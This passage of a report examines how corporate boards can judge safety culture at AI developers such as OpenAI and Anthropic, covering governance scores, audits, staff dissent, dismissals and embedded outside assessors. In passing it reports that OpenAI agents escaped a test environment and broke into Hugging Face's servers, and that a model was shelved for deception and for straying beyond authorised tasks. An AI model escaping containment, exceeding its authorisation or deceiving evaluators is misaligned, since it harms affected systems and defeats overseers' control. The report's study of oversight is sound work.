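Scores for risk governance as a whole, which includes culture, were also low. Anthropic led with 49%, followed by the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 with 38% and OpenAI with 35%. Google DeepMind scored 12%, and the median was 20%. A company that copied the best provision on each point from its competitors would have scored 75%. The gap was larger for governance than for any other part of the frameworks, so most developers could improve a lot by borrowing commitments other companies have already made. For example, only Anthropic described in detail a position similar to a chief risk officer, and the median score on that criterion was zero.

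These scores measure written promises, which companies may not keep. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers normally publish them. A company with good habits but a short framework would score too low.

The ranking also depends on which evidence is used. Meta scored 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers evidence such as safety research and model cards, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Neither table gives a director enough evidence to compare the two companies' cultures.

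The scores have two other weaknesses. SaferAI, which carried out the evaluation, had helped G42 write its framework, as the researchers disclose. Frameworks also change quickly, and Anthropic published a new version of its policy in February 2026, after the assessment had closed. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. A board can check for this by asking for a marked-up copy of every revision and the reason for each change. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, but directors should see that justification before they agree to the change.

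### Auditing the company as well as the model

Outsiders could assess what AI developers do, as well as what their documents say, if developers gave them access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors use confidential information to check developers' claims about safety and security. Their proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

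Supporters of auditing whole organisations argue that testing one part of a company can give a false picture of the rest. A model might pass every test while its developer lets a product manager switch off the safeguards. Unreleased models can also cause harm, because employees may use them internally or someone may steal them. Auditors would therefore need to interview staff, read governance records and see how the company divides its computing power, as well as examine the model.

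Brundage and colleagues propose matching the type of review to how fast each part of a developer's work changes. Software would monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as how a model behaves when customers use it. A new release or a serious incident would prompt a special review. Auditors would assess governance and safety culture in depth only from time to time, because these change more slowly.

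Culture at a fast-growing AI developer may change quickly, so boards could add rapid growth and the departure of senior safety staff to the events that prompt a review.

The proposal has four levels of assurance. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular AI system. A clean level 1 audit therefore gives a board very little evidence about culture. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and look more broadly at the organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4.

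Boards would receive the full audit report, while the public might see only a summary. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. To keep auditors independent, the proposal includes standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. It also includes a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry. Brundage and colleagues also want to find alternatives to the usual practice of companies paying their own auditors.

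Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might gain from a larger market for audits. That is a reason to examine their case for auditing carefully, but it doesn't weaken the argument that testing a model cannot show who has the power to ignore the results.

### The claim that 82% of AI workers have stayed silent

In October 2026, a survey by Movchan Agency seemed to offer direct evidence about behaviour inside the industry. Mousicos (2026) reported in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, on the news site Tech.co, that 82% of the AI workers surveyed had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half said this had happened more than once.

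The survey's 82% figure covers people who stayed silent about concerns over "safety, capability, or accuracy", though the headline was about safety. It would include an engineer who decided not to mention that a chatbot made more mistakes than the sales team claimed. The share who had stayed silent about a danger could be much lower.

The figure also depends on who answered. "AI workers" could mean people who test the most capable models at OpenAI, or people who add a chatbot to a bank's website. A reader needs to know how many people took part, who employed them, how Movchan found them and how many declined. Without that information, the 82% cannot support a claim about AI developers in general, let alone about one company. A larger sample would not remove the bias if people with something to report were more likely to take part.

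If people have worked for long enough, many will also answer yes when asked whether something has ever happened. If everyone had an independent 16% chance of holding back each year, more than 80% would have done so at least once in ten years. Nobody can tell whether AI workers are unusually quiet without asking the same question of other workers, such as engineers at banks. Some people who said nothing in the meeting may also have written to their manager afterwards.

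A board could ask the company's staff a better version: "In the past 12 months, did you hold back a safety concern in a meeting because raising it felt risky for your career?" It could then ask whether they raised the concern elsewhere. The board would have a figure it could use if it got the results by team and knew the response rate.

Boards should also ask why people stay silent. In Movchan's survey, 42% gave fear of an industry blacklist as a reason, and 40% gave fear of losing shares or share options. Directors can do little about a blacklist, but they can find out whether the company's share plan lets managers take shares away from someone who has raised a concern, and change the plan if it does.

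## OpenAI: what employees told the board, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, OpenAI's directors have received private complaints from executives, a letter from nearly the whole staff and an appeal from three researchers the company had just dismissed. They could also read public resignations and a staff petition. All of this came from people who chose to speak, and it often supported opposite conclusions.

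### Complaints about the chief executive

On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and said he had not been consistently candid with it. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who made the decision, explained their reasons on a podcast in May 2024. She said two executives had told the board in October 2023 that they could not trust Altman, and had sent screenshots and other documents. She also said Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could hardly judge whether those processes worked.

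If Toner's account is accurate, the board had direct evidence that bad news was not reaching it. The complaints were much weaker evidence of what engineers would do if a model failed a test before a launch. They also came from very few people. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had written a 52-page memo for the part-time directors. In a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said that much of the memo's evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned.

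Independent assessors could have tested the complaints by talking to more people. The auditors at Leeds Building Society interviewed 15% of its staff. At OpenAI, which had about 770 employees, that would have meant about 115 interviews. Toner said the directors acted in secret because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out. That may have been a sound reason not to start an assessment in November, but a board that already had a recent one would not have had to decide whether to start one then.

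### What a letter from almost everyone reveals

Within days of Altman's dismissal, more than 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. He was back as chief executive by the fifth day, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

The letter showed that the board had lost the staff's confidence and that employees could act together against the people at the top. It is weaker evidence of a healthy culture. Employees rarely defend a chief executive they fear, but these employees had other reasons to sign. Many expected to sell shares soon in a deal that the crisis put at risk, and anyone who refused to sign might have had to explain it to colleagues. The board had also given staff almost no explanation for the dismissal.

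Sutskever and Murati both signed the letter calling for Altman's return, although Sutskever had voted to remove him a few days earlier and Murati had supplied much of the evidence against him. Their signatures show that a person could have serious concerns about Altman and still want him back, perhaps because the company seemed about to collapse.

A director can judge the letter's value as evidence by comparing how likely it would have been if OpenAI's safety culture was good with how likely if it was poor. Suppose those chances were 90% and 80%. A director who started at a 50% chance that the culture was good should then raise it only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%, even though more than nine in ten employees signed the letter.

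None of its demands concerned how OpenAI tested models or handled objections. The board could have learned about these only by asking employees privately, one at a time.

### The law firm's review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They attributed the decision to remove him to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

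This is compatible with Toner's account. A board can lose trust in a chief executive without objecting to any particular product, and it then has little reason to believe the executive's reports about safety. The lawyers examined why the directors had acted, which is a different question from how much weight the company gave safety in its decisions. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot tell how much the lawyers learned about the second question.

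The lawyers also found that the old board had acted without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer its concerns. Along with the summary, OpenAI announced several governance changes, including an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors.

### Exit agreements and the right to warn

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about this and was embarrassed. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and removed the clauses that month. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* quotes Altman's aim that employees should "raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so".

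The clauses could deter criticism even if OpenAI never enforced them, since a former employee with most of their savings in the company would probably not take the risk. They also made all other evidence about departures less reliable. If 20 people left in a year and none criticised the company, the board could not tell whether they were content or bound by an agreement. Yet a director could have found the problem by asking for the standard exit papers and reading them, perhaps the easiest check in OpenAI's history.

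Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future superintelligent systems, resigned the same month. He wrote publicly that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had struggled to get computing power. According to The Decoder, he claimed that OpenAI had not kept a promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety, and Altman later reaffirmed the promise.

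The board could largely settle this disagreement from the company's usage records if it first defined safety work. If the definition includes the filters that stop a chatbot giving offensive answers, the total might reach 20% without Leike's former team receiving any extra chips.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI developers, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that prevent criticism about risk, to support open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed. OpenAI replied that it already had a hotline and a safety committee.

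All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Their anonymity may be better evidence about the culture than the letter's text, because it shows that at least four people did not want their employer to know they had asked for protection. But four people are a tiny part of the staff, and some may have wanted to avoid publicity more than punishment. The board could not interview them without trying to identify them, which would have confirmed their fears. It could have used an anonymous survey to ask all employees whether they would sign such a letter under their own names, and why.

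### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in late May 2024, less than two weeks after Leike's criticism. Altman was a member of the committee until that September, so during those months any complaint to it about him would also have gone to him.

In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's oversight part of their agreements to let OpenAI restructure, which gave it a stronger legal position than most board committees at AI developers have. But its power to delay a launch helps only if it learns about a problem before the launch. By Toner's account, the board in 2023 had full authority over the chief executive but little reliable information.

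### A reorganised team, a petition and a new director

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Financial Times then reported that at the end of that month OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) sets out both accounts, which agree that responsibility for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity now belongs to senior staff in different teams. According to OpenAI, research leaders for the main risks all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

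The two sides mainly disagree about whether a team still exists after its work is divided this way. Directors can leave that question alone and ask who now sees all the results together. Suppose a new model falls just short of the danger level in both cybersecurity and improving other AI systems. Each specialist could truthfully report a pass, although a model that is nearly dangerous in both ways may be worse than either result suggests. If the specialists each name a different person, nobody is combining the results. If Jain's office combines them and can show the board when it last did so, the reorganisation may have lost little.

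Before October 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. The number of signatures shows that concern about the pace of AI development reached well beyond a few unhappy people. It also suggests that hundreds of employees thought it was safe to sign, which is evidence that OpenAI had not silenced everyone.

A director still can't tell from the total which employees signed. If a company had 5,000 employees, 394 signatories would be about 8% of them. A director would draw a different conclusion if they included most of the people who test models than if 8% of every department had signed. The board could ask an outside analyst to count signatures by department and seniority without passing on any names. It should also check a year later whether signatories have left or missed promotion more often than similar colleagues.

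When Christiano joined the foundation's board and its safety committee in September, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He stressed that these figures were subjective beliefs, and that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

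A board that appoints someone who publicly holds such views has accepted at least some challenge, but the appointment doesn't yet show whether the committee will act on it. Christiano's standard is that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify. This suits safety culture well, because outsiders can check whether a company postponed a release or published an unwelcome report. But a director's main advantage is the right to see evidence that outsiders can't, and a director who relied only on public evidence would waste it.

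### A broken culture and a shelved model

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. He then resigned and published an essay in the Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) summarises his argument that OpenAI releases systems and strengthens the safeguards when problems appear, but advanced AI needs safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care.

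OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. In late September, days before the essay appeared, news broke that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

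This is the strongest public evidence in OpenAI's favour, because the company postponed a launch over a failed test. A director in the invented case of the 1 June launch would hope to see the same decision. But OpenAI made it a few months after the Hugging Face incident, when regulators and journalists were watching closely. Directors would learn more about the company's normal habits from postponements before July 2026.

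Robinson's essay is one person's judgement, and people who resign in protest are bound to be more critical than those who stay, but he was unusually well placed to see how launches worked. His complaint can be consistent with the shelved release, since a company may stop a model that clearly fails its tests and still rush the testing.

The board could examine the 12 launches that Robinson worked on. Directors could do this without any knowledge of machine learning by comparing three dates for each launch: the launch date the company set, the date of the last important test result and the date the safety report was ready. If OpenAI finished most of the reports the night before launch, that would support Robinson's account. If testers usually had weeks to spare, or OpenAI often delayed launches to give them more time, that would support the company's.

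### The dismissals of October 2026

At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In its first statement, which appears in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), the company said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and had uncovered a pattern of misconduct.

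On 9 October, OpenAI again defended its decision to fire the three safety researchers, after they published a letter to its safety committee and two other oversight groups. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not say publicly what information each person had mishandled. It also sent staff a memo, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

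OpenAI's position is reasonable for an AI developer. A leak about how a model works could help a competitor or a thief, and a company that ignored breaches of its security rules would have a poor safety culture too. Employers often have good reason to keep the details of a dismissal private.

The researchers disputed the company's account of what they had done. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni wrote that he believed the company had dismissed all three for putting safety before its near-term interests.

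In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a separate explanation for each of them. They also denied leaking information for a press article about new kinds of models that would be harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their efforts to get AI developers to agree on limits for such models.

Much of this leaves records that a director could check:

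| Subject | The researchers' account | Evidence the board could request |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak's contact with METR | He tried to follow policies that the company was still writing | Each dated version of the policy, his instructions, and METR's copies of what he sent |
| Balesni's work with other companies | Executives and board members knew about it, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents | His messages to them, and the documents before and after his edits |
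| Wang's access to an executive's email | She had permission, asked for its removal when she no longer needed it, and reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes | Her requests to the IT department, the access log and her message to the executive |
| Rumours that they had shared a board-level memo | The company never raised this with them | The investigators' notes and questions |

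The records could support either side. The company's case would look much stronger if it had told Korbak in writing in August not to send METR a certain kind of document and he sent one in September. It would look weak if the rule first appeared in writing after he had sent the document.

Balesni says that some board members knew about his work, which makes them witnesses. They should tell the reviewers what they knew and let others draw the conclusions.

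### What the board could learn without deciding who was right

The main warning in the letter from Korbak and colleagues was that the dismissals, and the way the company communicated about them, had made the people who remained afraid to speak and work as they had before. They argued that if conduct that was normal one month can end a career the next, everybody has to guess what is allowed. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) covers the company's response to this claim.

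A chilling effect does not depend on whether the dismissals were fair, because employees react to what they believe happened, and most will never see the evidence. A fully justified dismissal can frighten careful people if the company explains it badly, while an unfair one might have little effect if everyone thinks the circumstances were unique. The board can therefore look for a chilling effect without waiting for a verdict on the three cases.

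The board could start by checking whether the rules on sharing documents are clear. An outside assessor would give 20 safety researchers the same short description of a document and ask whether they were allowed to send the document to METR. If 19 gave the same answer and it matched the policy, the rule would be clear. If ten said yes and ten said no, the company would have a problem whatever the three had done.

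The assessor could next compare how often safety staff contacted outside evaluators before and after the dismissals. Counts from calendars and meeting records would be enough. The company should not search people's messages for signs of fear, because that would make them more afraid. A drop in contact might only mean that the Hugging Face investigation had ended, so the board would also need to ask staff anonymously, with a question such as "Since 1 October, have you decided not to raise a safety concern, or not to contact an outside evaluator, because you feared punishment?"

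An assessor can also check whether the company disciplines employees consistently. If five people in sales and engineering had shared confidential material without permission in the past two years and all had received warnings, dismissing three safety researchers for similar conduct would need a special explanation. If the company had dismissed those five as well, the researchers' dismissals would look like ordinary enforcement. The assessor would have to compare how sensitive the material was, and so few cases could never prove a motive.

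The board should also find out who led the investigation. If that person reported to an executive whose plans the three had criticised, the directors should have someone independent repeat the important parts. And they could check whether OpenAI shared the letter widely inside the company, as Korbak and colleagues had asked.

The researchers' letter made three recommendations. It asked OpenAI to keep its models possible to monitor and to honour its promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company. It also asked OpenAI to reaffirm publicly that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to set out how they may work with outside safety organisations. Under California's SB 53, directors receive a quarterly report on concerns that staff raise anonymously, but a letter like this one reaches them only because its writers no longer risk losing their jobs.

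### Outside assessors inside the company

On 12 September, after a similar pledge by Anthropic, Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI developer under agreed terms of access.

Apollo Research, one of the four, had already argued for such assessors in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Like Brundage and colleagues, it argued that testing a finished model is not enough, because many risks depend on the procedures, controls and norms around it, such as how staff respond when the model behaves badly. This comes close to an argument for assessing culture, but the pilots concentrate on models and safeguards.

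Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces many of the terms:

| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to escape their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
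| METR | Bad behaviour by a model in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access, and may also test OpenAI's monitoring again |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, without payment |

Transluce published its conditions in the most detail. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will work at OpenAI's offices and see a handful of models, including at least one that only employees use. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts of earlier tests and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce describes the team's access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

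If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. It can also approach the committee directly. This gives part-time directors information that doesn't pass through the managers being assessed.

### Talking to employees

The rules on conversations matter most for safety culture. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains that OpenAI has approved certain employees in advance to talk to Apollo's team. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must inform OpenAI before talking substantively with that person. The assessors can also ask to speak to more people.

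In the invented case of the 1 June launch, suppose the evaluator who saw the failed test meets an assessor in the canteen and starts to explain that nobody repeated it. If the evaluator is not on the approved list, the assessor has to stop the conversation and tell OpenAI that the two have spoken. An evaluator worried about their career would probably say nothing to the assessor.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

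Some check on what employees say is sensible. Sutskever's memo shows how easily second-hand claims can reach a board untested, and a frank remark in a canteen may be wrong. But American nuclear inspectors deal with this by comparing several sources, and any employee may speak to them. Limiting assessors to a list of approved speakers and giving the company a say over what they can use protects the company from errors, but also keeps assessors from learning much of what they need to know about its culture.

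### What the assessors can publish

Apollo and Transluce control their own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask for redactions before they publish. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. It can still remove confidential evidence that supports the finding, so readers may have to accept some conclusions without seeing the evidence for them.

Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's employees use. These may be the company's most capable models, and outsiders know the least about them. Transluce can report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

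The general principles for assessors that OpenAI published in September also ask for time to fix problems before a report is published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense if the report would show attackers how to exploit a weakness. The committee should get the finding at the start of the delay, when it can still press for a fix.

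Transluce will give the committee its unredacted findings. Directors could compare them with the redacted version to see what managers removed. Managers probably removed details of how a safeguard works for security reasons, but if they removed an account of an executive overruling a warning, directors would learn something about the company's culture, even though the report is not about culture.

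### Too narrow a promise?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what the assessors have missed. Korbak said Altman's promise had been "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

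Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners, although he compared Goodfire's part to contract work. He too concluded that the pilots did not meet Altman's pledge, which OpenAI had not mentioned when it announced them.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, which it expects to deepen over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

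In September, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, had recommended a more demanding arrangement: continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate a problem. By this standard, a six-week visit is a trial. A company can also prepare for a short visit, but people find it hard to stay on their best behaviour for a year.

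In early December, the business news site EconoTimes reported a further complaint from Apollo in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a firm conclusion. If so, the committee should be careful with a report that finds no trouble, because the assessors may have had no chance to find any.

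The committee could get more from the pilots by meeting each team without managers present. It could ask how long OpenAI took to answer requests, which ones it refused and who decided, and how employees reacted when an assessor found a fault in their work. Assessors could still answer in private despite the limits on publishing what employees say. If OpenAI thinks the limits also rule out private answers, the committee can ask the company to change them.

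## Anthropic: reporting channels, public dissent and outside review

Anthropic has published detailed rules for how staff concerns should reach its directors, and it scored highest for risk governance among the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed. But in the autumn of 2026 a researcher resigned in protest, an outside evaluator criticised one of its risk reports, and more than 1,000 people signed a statement calling the company unsafe. Some of these facts concern Anthropic's strategy or its technical judgement, so a director should not count them all as evidence for or against its safety culture.

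### A channel for breaches of the safety policy

The current version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has been in force since 8 July. It lets employees report a possible breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can send the report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. Reports about the officer must go to at least one board member. Such reports could be common, because the officer also approves decisions to develop and release models.

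Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, record what it finds and protect the person who reported. The board receives an update every quarter on all reports, including those that investigators rejected. If investigators confirm a report that involves a material safety risk, the company tells the board promptly and may tell the public. A page of totals might count as a quarterly update, so directors should ask for the reports themselves, as SB 53 requires for the channel it mandates.

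Anthropic's reporting channel covers only breaches of its safety policy. When the company first published its reporting rules, AIWI, a group that works on whistleblowing at AI companies, pointed out that they were not a complete whistleblowing policy and that unpublished policies covered other misconduct. But the rules seemed to let outside research partners and evaluators use the channel, which SB 53 does not require. Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, the hotline company whose records Stubben and Welch studied.

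Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Employees whose agreements contain a non-disparagement clause may reveal that it exists. This addresses an old complaint. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic once put secret non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and dropped them only after critics attacked OpenAI for a similar practice. As at OpenAI, a director can check the promise by reading the exit agreements.

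The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the number of reports or their outcomes, and the company's online change log included no count up to May 2026. The closest thing in the log is an October 2024 entry in which Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's capabilities. Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal.

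Anthropic responded to the late tests partly by extending the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, because it thought the shorter interval led to rushed work. That may well be right, but relaxing a rule after breaking it is also how breaking rules becomes normal, so a director would want to know whether the evaluators had asked for the change.

### What changed in February 2026

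The May 2025 version of the policy described a process for notifying Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer anonymously. Anthropic released new rules to staff in February 2026 and published them in March. The new rules added recipients and let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach, which is easier than accusing a colleague.

On 24 February, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. It now recommends safety measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone. Its own plans appear in a public roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments". Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

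So employees gained more ways to report a breach in the same month that the company cut back its commitments. The policy's danger thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research. They don't cover help with cyberattacks, although Anthropic tests for this before each release. If the evaluator in the invented case of the 1 June launch worked at Anthropic, they might therefore have no breach to report, even if the company launched the model without repeating the failed test.

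GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### What reaches the board, and when

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and its reasons for continuing to develop and release them. Staff experts draft the report and ask colleagues to look for weaknesses in it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses most of the directors, have different roles at different points:

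| Matter | Who decides | Role of the board and the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| A Risk Report and the plans that depend on it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Both receive the decision, the report and colleagues' feedback afterwards |
| A Risk Report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose risks anyway | The board and the Trust | Both must approve the report |
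| The choice of outside reviewers for a Risk Report | The company, if the Trust approves | The company consults the board |
| A change to the policy | The board | The company consults the Trust |

The feedback is probably the best evidence about culture that the policy gives directors, because it contains criticism from people who know the models. Directors should check that they receive the comments themselves and not a summary. They ordinarily see the comments only after the chief executive has decided.

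Anthropic used to require that all staff with regular clearance receive the full report. In July, it reduced that requirement to 200 employees, and it can now give the rest a version with minimal redactions. It cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. Both are good reasons, but fewer employees can now notice if the published version leaves out something important.

About once a year, an outside firm must also check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. This review does not cover whether the company's decisions were good.

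### The Trust and the share offering

Anthropic describes the Trust as five people with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. They have no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, had joined the Trust, it said that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company and advise the board on critical decisions. Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, became a trustee in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

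Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. Its main power is to elect and remove a majority of the directors, but its appointees can lose their majority when one of them leaves. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists seven board seats in early October, four of them for the Trust to fill. One of the four was vacant, so the Trust's appointees held three of the six occupied seats. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie.

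Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. It told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the Trust would keep its power to elect most directors, while a special share would give the founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters and on the remaining directors. Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. Anthropic's employees could therefore oppose a board by voting, whereas OpenAI's had to threaten to leave. A director who expects to need the Trust's support should know how Anthropic's employees might vote.

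According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, the filing also describes a board safety and risk committee that helps oversee the safety and security of models. Anthropic says in the filing that it may delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use because of test results. Sharma asks who ensures that the company gets the required approvals before going ahead, and how the managers, the board and the Trust would settle a disagreement. Outside shareholders can do little to enforce the Trust's terms, because they can sue only after holding at least 10% of a certain class of votes for a year.

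Academics interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought the structure left the company wide leeway to decide whether it was benefiting society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. Stokel-Walker asks in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) who could say no when safety and profit conflict.

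All these documents describe authority, so a director can learn from them who may stop a launch but not whether an evaluator would dare to ask for a delay.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that neither they nor their competitors were acting responsibly, according to Huamani (2026). He accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*).

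Coxon gave up shares to say this, leaving two months before he would have received any, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He pointed out that he no longer gained from a higher valuation of the company. His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, though it doesn't show that he was right.

His accusation is about strategy, and it applies to the whole industry. A company could handle every failed test properly and still be building something it should not build. To learn about Anthropic's culture from his resignation, the board would need to ask him whether he had raised his objections inside the company, who answered him, and whether anyone treated him differently afterwards.

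The public response from inside Anthropic is more informative about culture. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), the company's head of alignment research echoed Coxon's concerns and admitted that Anthropic had no clear solution for aligning such powerful systems. If people at a company feared to speak, a senior employee would be unlikely to agree in public with someone who had just resigned in protest. But senior people can usually speak out more safely than junior ones, and the agreement between these two did not lead Anthropic to change course.

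### METR and the August risk report

METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, also examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving. On 5 November 2026, after seeing internal data, it estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration.

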